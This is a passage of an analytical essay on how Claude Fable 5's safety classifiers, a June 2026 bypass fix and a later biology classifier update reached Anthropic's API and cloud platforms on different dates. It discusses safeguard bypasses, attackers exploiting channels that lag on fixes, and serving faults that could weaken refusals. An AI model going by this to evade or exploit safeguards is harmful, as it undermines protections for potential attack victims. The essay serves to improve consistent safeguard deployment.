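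The cloud platforms followed quickly. IsDown, a website that copies companies' status notices, lists Anthropic's notice at 12:50 a.m. on June 13 (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and the AWS notice 36 minutes later (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). The times are probably in UTC, in which case it was still June 12 in the United States. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant on June 12.

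The notices show when the companies told their customers, which may not be when access ended. Still, AWS seems able to withdraw a model almost as fast as Anthropic can. Withdrawing a model is easier than installing a new classifier, which needs testing first.

The suspension also kept the channels equal while Anthropic worked on a fix, since the public had no access to Fable 5 on any channel for 19 days. If the model had stayed online, each cloud would have run the old classifier until it installed the new one, and anyone who knew the technique could have switched to the cloud that updated last.

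Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic was right, a cloud that kept the old classifier for another week would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and a later bypass might expose something more dangerous.

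### When each cloud got it back

The government lifted the controls on June 30. 9to5Mac, quoting Politico, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform and apps. It promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Bedrock was probably among the first places the model returned, although Anthropic's wording suggested the clouds would come last. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports an answer from the model at 15:50 Japan time on July 1, or 2:50 a.m. in New York. In its 8:00 a.m. update, 9to5Mac was still waiting for the model to return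 to Anthropic's own services, and it reported the return at 3:30 p.m. It gives no time zone, but 8:00 a.m. anywhere in the United States is hours after the Bedrock test. However, Anthropic's own API may have been working before 9to5Mac noticed.

But the model's return to Bedrock was uneven. Classmethod found it listed in five regions, up from two in June, and could call it through the bedrock-runtime endpoint using a profile that routes requests within the United States. Calls using a second profile, which routes requests worldwide, failed. One of the errors concerned the customer's data retention setting.

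The bedrock-mantle endpoint at first returned an error that the model did not exist. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available there by July 5. Classmethod had not tried that endpoint in June, so the model may have been launching there for the first time rather than returning late.

This patchy service may explain why Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), which covers the week of June 29, describes AWS as still working to get Fable 5 back onto Bedrock. That account conflicts with Classmethod's test. The software company Box lists July 1 as the release date of the AWS-hosted version it offers its customers, which agrees with the test.

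The dates for the other clouds are vaguer. In a forum post announcing Claude Sonnet 5, Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". The later release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) run to August 15 but don't list its return. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports only that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry got access soon after July 1. GitHub announced on July 1 that Copilot had Fable 5 again, in a post copied by traeai (2026), but Copilot is a separate product from Foundry.

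| Channel | When Fable 5 returned | Evidence that the new classifier came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API and Anthropic's apps | July 1 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Bedrock, bedrock-runtime | July 1 | AWS's general statement about stronger guardrails |
| Bedrock, bedrock-mantle | Between July 1 and July 5, if it was there before | The same statement |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Exact date unclear | Anthropic operates it, but neither company addressed it separately |
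| Google Cloud | Soon after July 1, exact date unclear | Only Anthropic's general announcement |
| Microsoft Foundry | Soon after July 1, exact date unclear | Only Anthropic's general announcement |

Every cloud probably received the new classifier before it turned Fable 5 back on. Anthropic introduced the classifier to address the problem that had led to the controls, and relaunching the model anywhere without it would have risked a second order. But nobody seems to have published a test of it on a cloud. Classmethod listed the new classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but in its one successful request it asked the model to confirm its name, which no cybersecurity classifier would block.

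### Amazon's double role

Amazon sold Fable 5 and employed the researchers who found the bypass. 9to5Mac, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that conversations between Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and the White House helped prompt the order.

AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock the next day with "even stronger guardrails". She added that AWS's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She did not mention that Amazon's researchers had reported the bypass.

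A host is well placed to test safeguards because it can send requests through the same servers its customers use and check that an update works there before release. But AWS also had a commercial reason to reassure customers about a model it was about to sell again. Its earlier report is stronger evidence of independence than its later praise, because the report led to AWS losing a product it had launched days before.

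The post is weaker evidence about Bedrock in particular because it describes an automatic fallback that Bedrock didn't have. Herzog wrote that Fable 5 automatically falls back to Opus 4.8 when the guardrails block a request, as it did in Anthropic's own apps. She may have been describing the model in general, and her remark about stronger guardrails could be general too, although it comes in a sentence about Bedrock.

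### The biology update that reached the clouds later

The second change went the other way. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that define which content to block. It described harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

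Anthropic announced the result on August 7. In its tests, Fable 5 handed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Patients could more often get help with lab results and symptoms, and doctors with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

In June, the safeguards rerouted 48.6 percent of the health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues typed into Anthropic's website. If the 85 percent reduction applied equally to those questions, the share would fall to about 7 percent (48.6% × 0.15).

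A note on Anthropic's help page dates the update to August 6 on the company's own apps and platform, with Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS "to follow". The announcement does not mention the cloud platforms.

None of the companies appears to have published the dates on which they did. Anthropic later revised the help page to cover Fable 5.1, released on August 31, and to describe error rates as of September, but the note remained. Either the clouds were still waiting more than three weeks later, or nobody had updated the note. Google Cloud's release notes up to August 15 do not mention the new classifier, but they also omit Fable 5's return in July, so the omission is weak evidence that the classifier had not arrived there.

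Until the update arrived, the cloud platforms were stricter than Anthropic's own service. Suppose a hospital's software sends 10,000 medical questions a month and the old classifier blocks 2,000 of them. The new classifier would block 85 percent fewer, or 300. For each month of delay, the hospital would go without 1,700 answers unless it had set up fallback.

The delay did not make biological misuse easier, and it may even have been useful. A classifier that allows more harmless questions might also allow some dangerous ones that its developers failed to anticipate. If the new version had this flaw, the channels still on the old version would have stayed protected while Anthropic found it.

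Of the channels waiting for the classifier update, Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry are the most surprising, because Anthropic operates Claude on both. Anthropic has not explained the delay. The services may have separate release schedules, or Anthropic may want to watch the update on one service before extending it to others. Customers can't assume that a channel gets classifier updates at the same time as the Claude API just because Anthropic runs both.

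The announcement says Anthropic measured the 85 percent reduction "across our product surfaces". The clouds did not yet have the update, so the phrase probably meant Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's safety policy also uses the words "product surfaces", and the announcement slightly strengthens the narrower reading of them, under which they would not cover a cloud marketplace. However, a product announcement is a poor guide to the meaning of a safety commitment.

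### The three faults of 2025

Channels can also differ in parts of the service other than classifiers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. It began on August 5, and a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much worse on August 29. The share of affected requests varied enormously by channel:

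| Channel | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Claude API and Anthropic's apps | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour (August 31) |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18 percent at the peak |
| Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004 percent between August 27 and September 16 |

The figures are not fully comparable because those for Anthropic's services and Bedrock include peaks, while the one for Vertex AI covers about three weeks. Even so, the figure for the worst hour on Anthropic's own services was almost 90 times the peak on Bedrock. Some users also fared worse than the averages suggest. The system tended to keep sending a user to the same group of servers, so a user who got one bad answer was likely to get more.

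The other two faults affected the Claude API but not the cloud platforms. One was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other arose when Anthropic changed the code that chooses each token, which exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes excluded the most likely token from its choices.

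Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and each needs its own adjustments, so the same weights can produce different answers on different channels. In this case, Anthropic's own service was affected most.

These faults degraded output quality, and Anthropic did not report that any of them weakened a safeguard. But they cast some doubt on whether refusal training works equally well wherever the weights are the same. The first few tokens of a response often determine whether the model refuses or helps, so a fault that made the system skip the most likely token might occasionally cause a model to start helping with a request it would normally refuse.

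Such a fault could be hard to notice. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic's staff cannot see traffic on Bedrock, so they would depend even more on reports from AWS and its customers there.

The fix for the first fault also reached the channels at different times. Anthropic began deploying it on September 4 and finished on its own services and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18.

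### When a late update makes a channel weaker

A channel that receives a classifier update late is easier to misuse in the meantime if the new classifier blocks more, and refuses more harmless requests if it blocks less. When an update does both, for example by closing one loophole and permitting more clinical questions, the delayed channel can be easier to attack and also more likely to refuse doctors' harmless questions.

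| Update | What a late channel would have | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| New cybersecurity classifier, July 2026 | Weaker protection, if it offered Fable 5 with the old classifier | Possible victims of an attack |
| New biology classifier, August 2026 | More false positives | Patients, doctors and students |
| Repair of a serving fault, September 2025 | More poor answers | The channel's customers |

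Even a short delay can leave a channel out of date for much of the year if updates are frequent. Suppose that a developer updates its classifiers 12 times a year and a cloud installs each update 10 days late. If the delays do not overlap, the cloud is behind for:

12 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 33% of the year

If half of the updates make the safeguards stricter, the cloud service has weaker protection than the developer's API for about 16 percent of the year. A tester who compared the two services on a random day would usually find no difference, because the versions would match two days out of three.

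Based on these numbers, developers should probably treat the two kinds of update differently. A developer can reasonably introduce a looser classifier on one channel first, since the others keep the stricter one. A stricter classifier should reach every channel as close to the same time as possible, and a serious enough vulnerability may justify suspending the model wherever the fix isn't ready. However, a rushed classifier makes more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that the July version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users within days.

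Announcements of tighter classifiers also need some care, because attackers could learn from a list of channels still awaiting a jailbreak fix where the jailbreak still worked. The note on Anthropic's help page named four channels that still had the old biology classifier, which was useful to customers and harmless to the public because the old version was stricter.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's proposal, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort each attack takes and how easily other people could learn the technique. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

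The proposal sets no deadline for finishing that work on every channel. The three largest cloud companies are helping to write it, so they could add a deadline and require publication of the date each service installed the fix.
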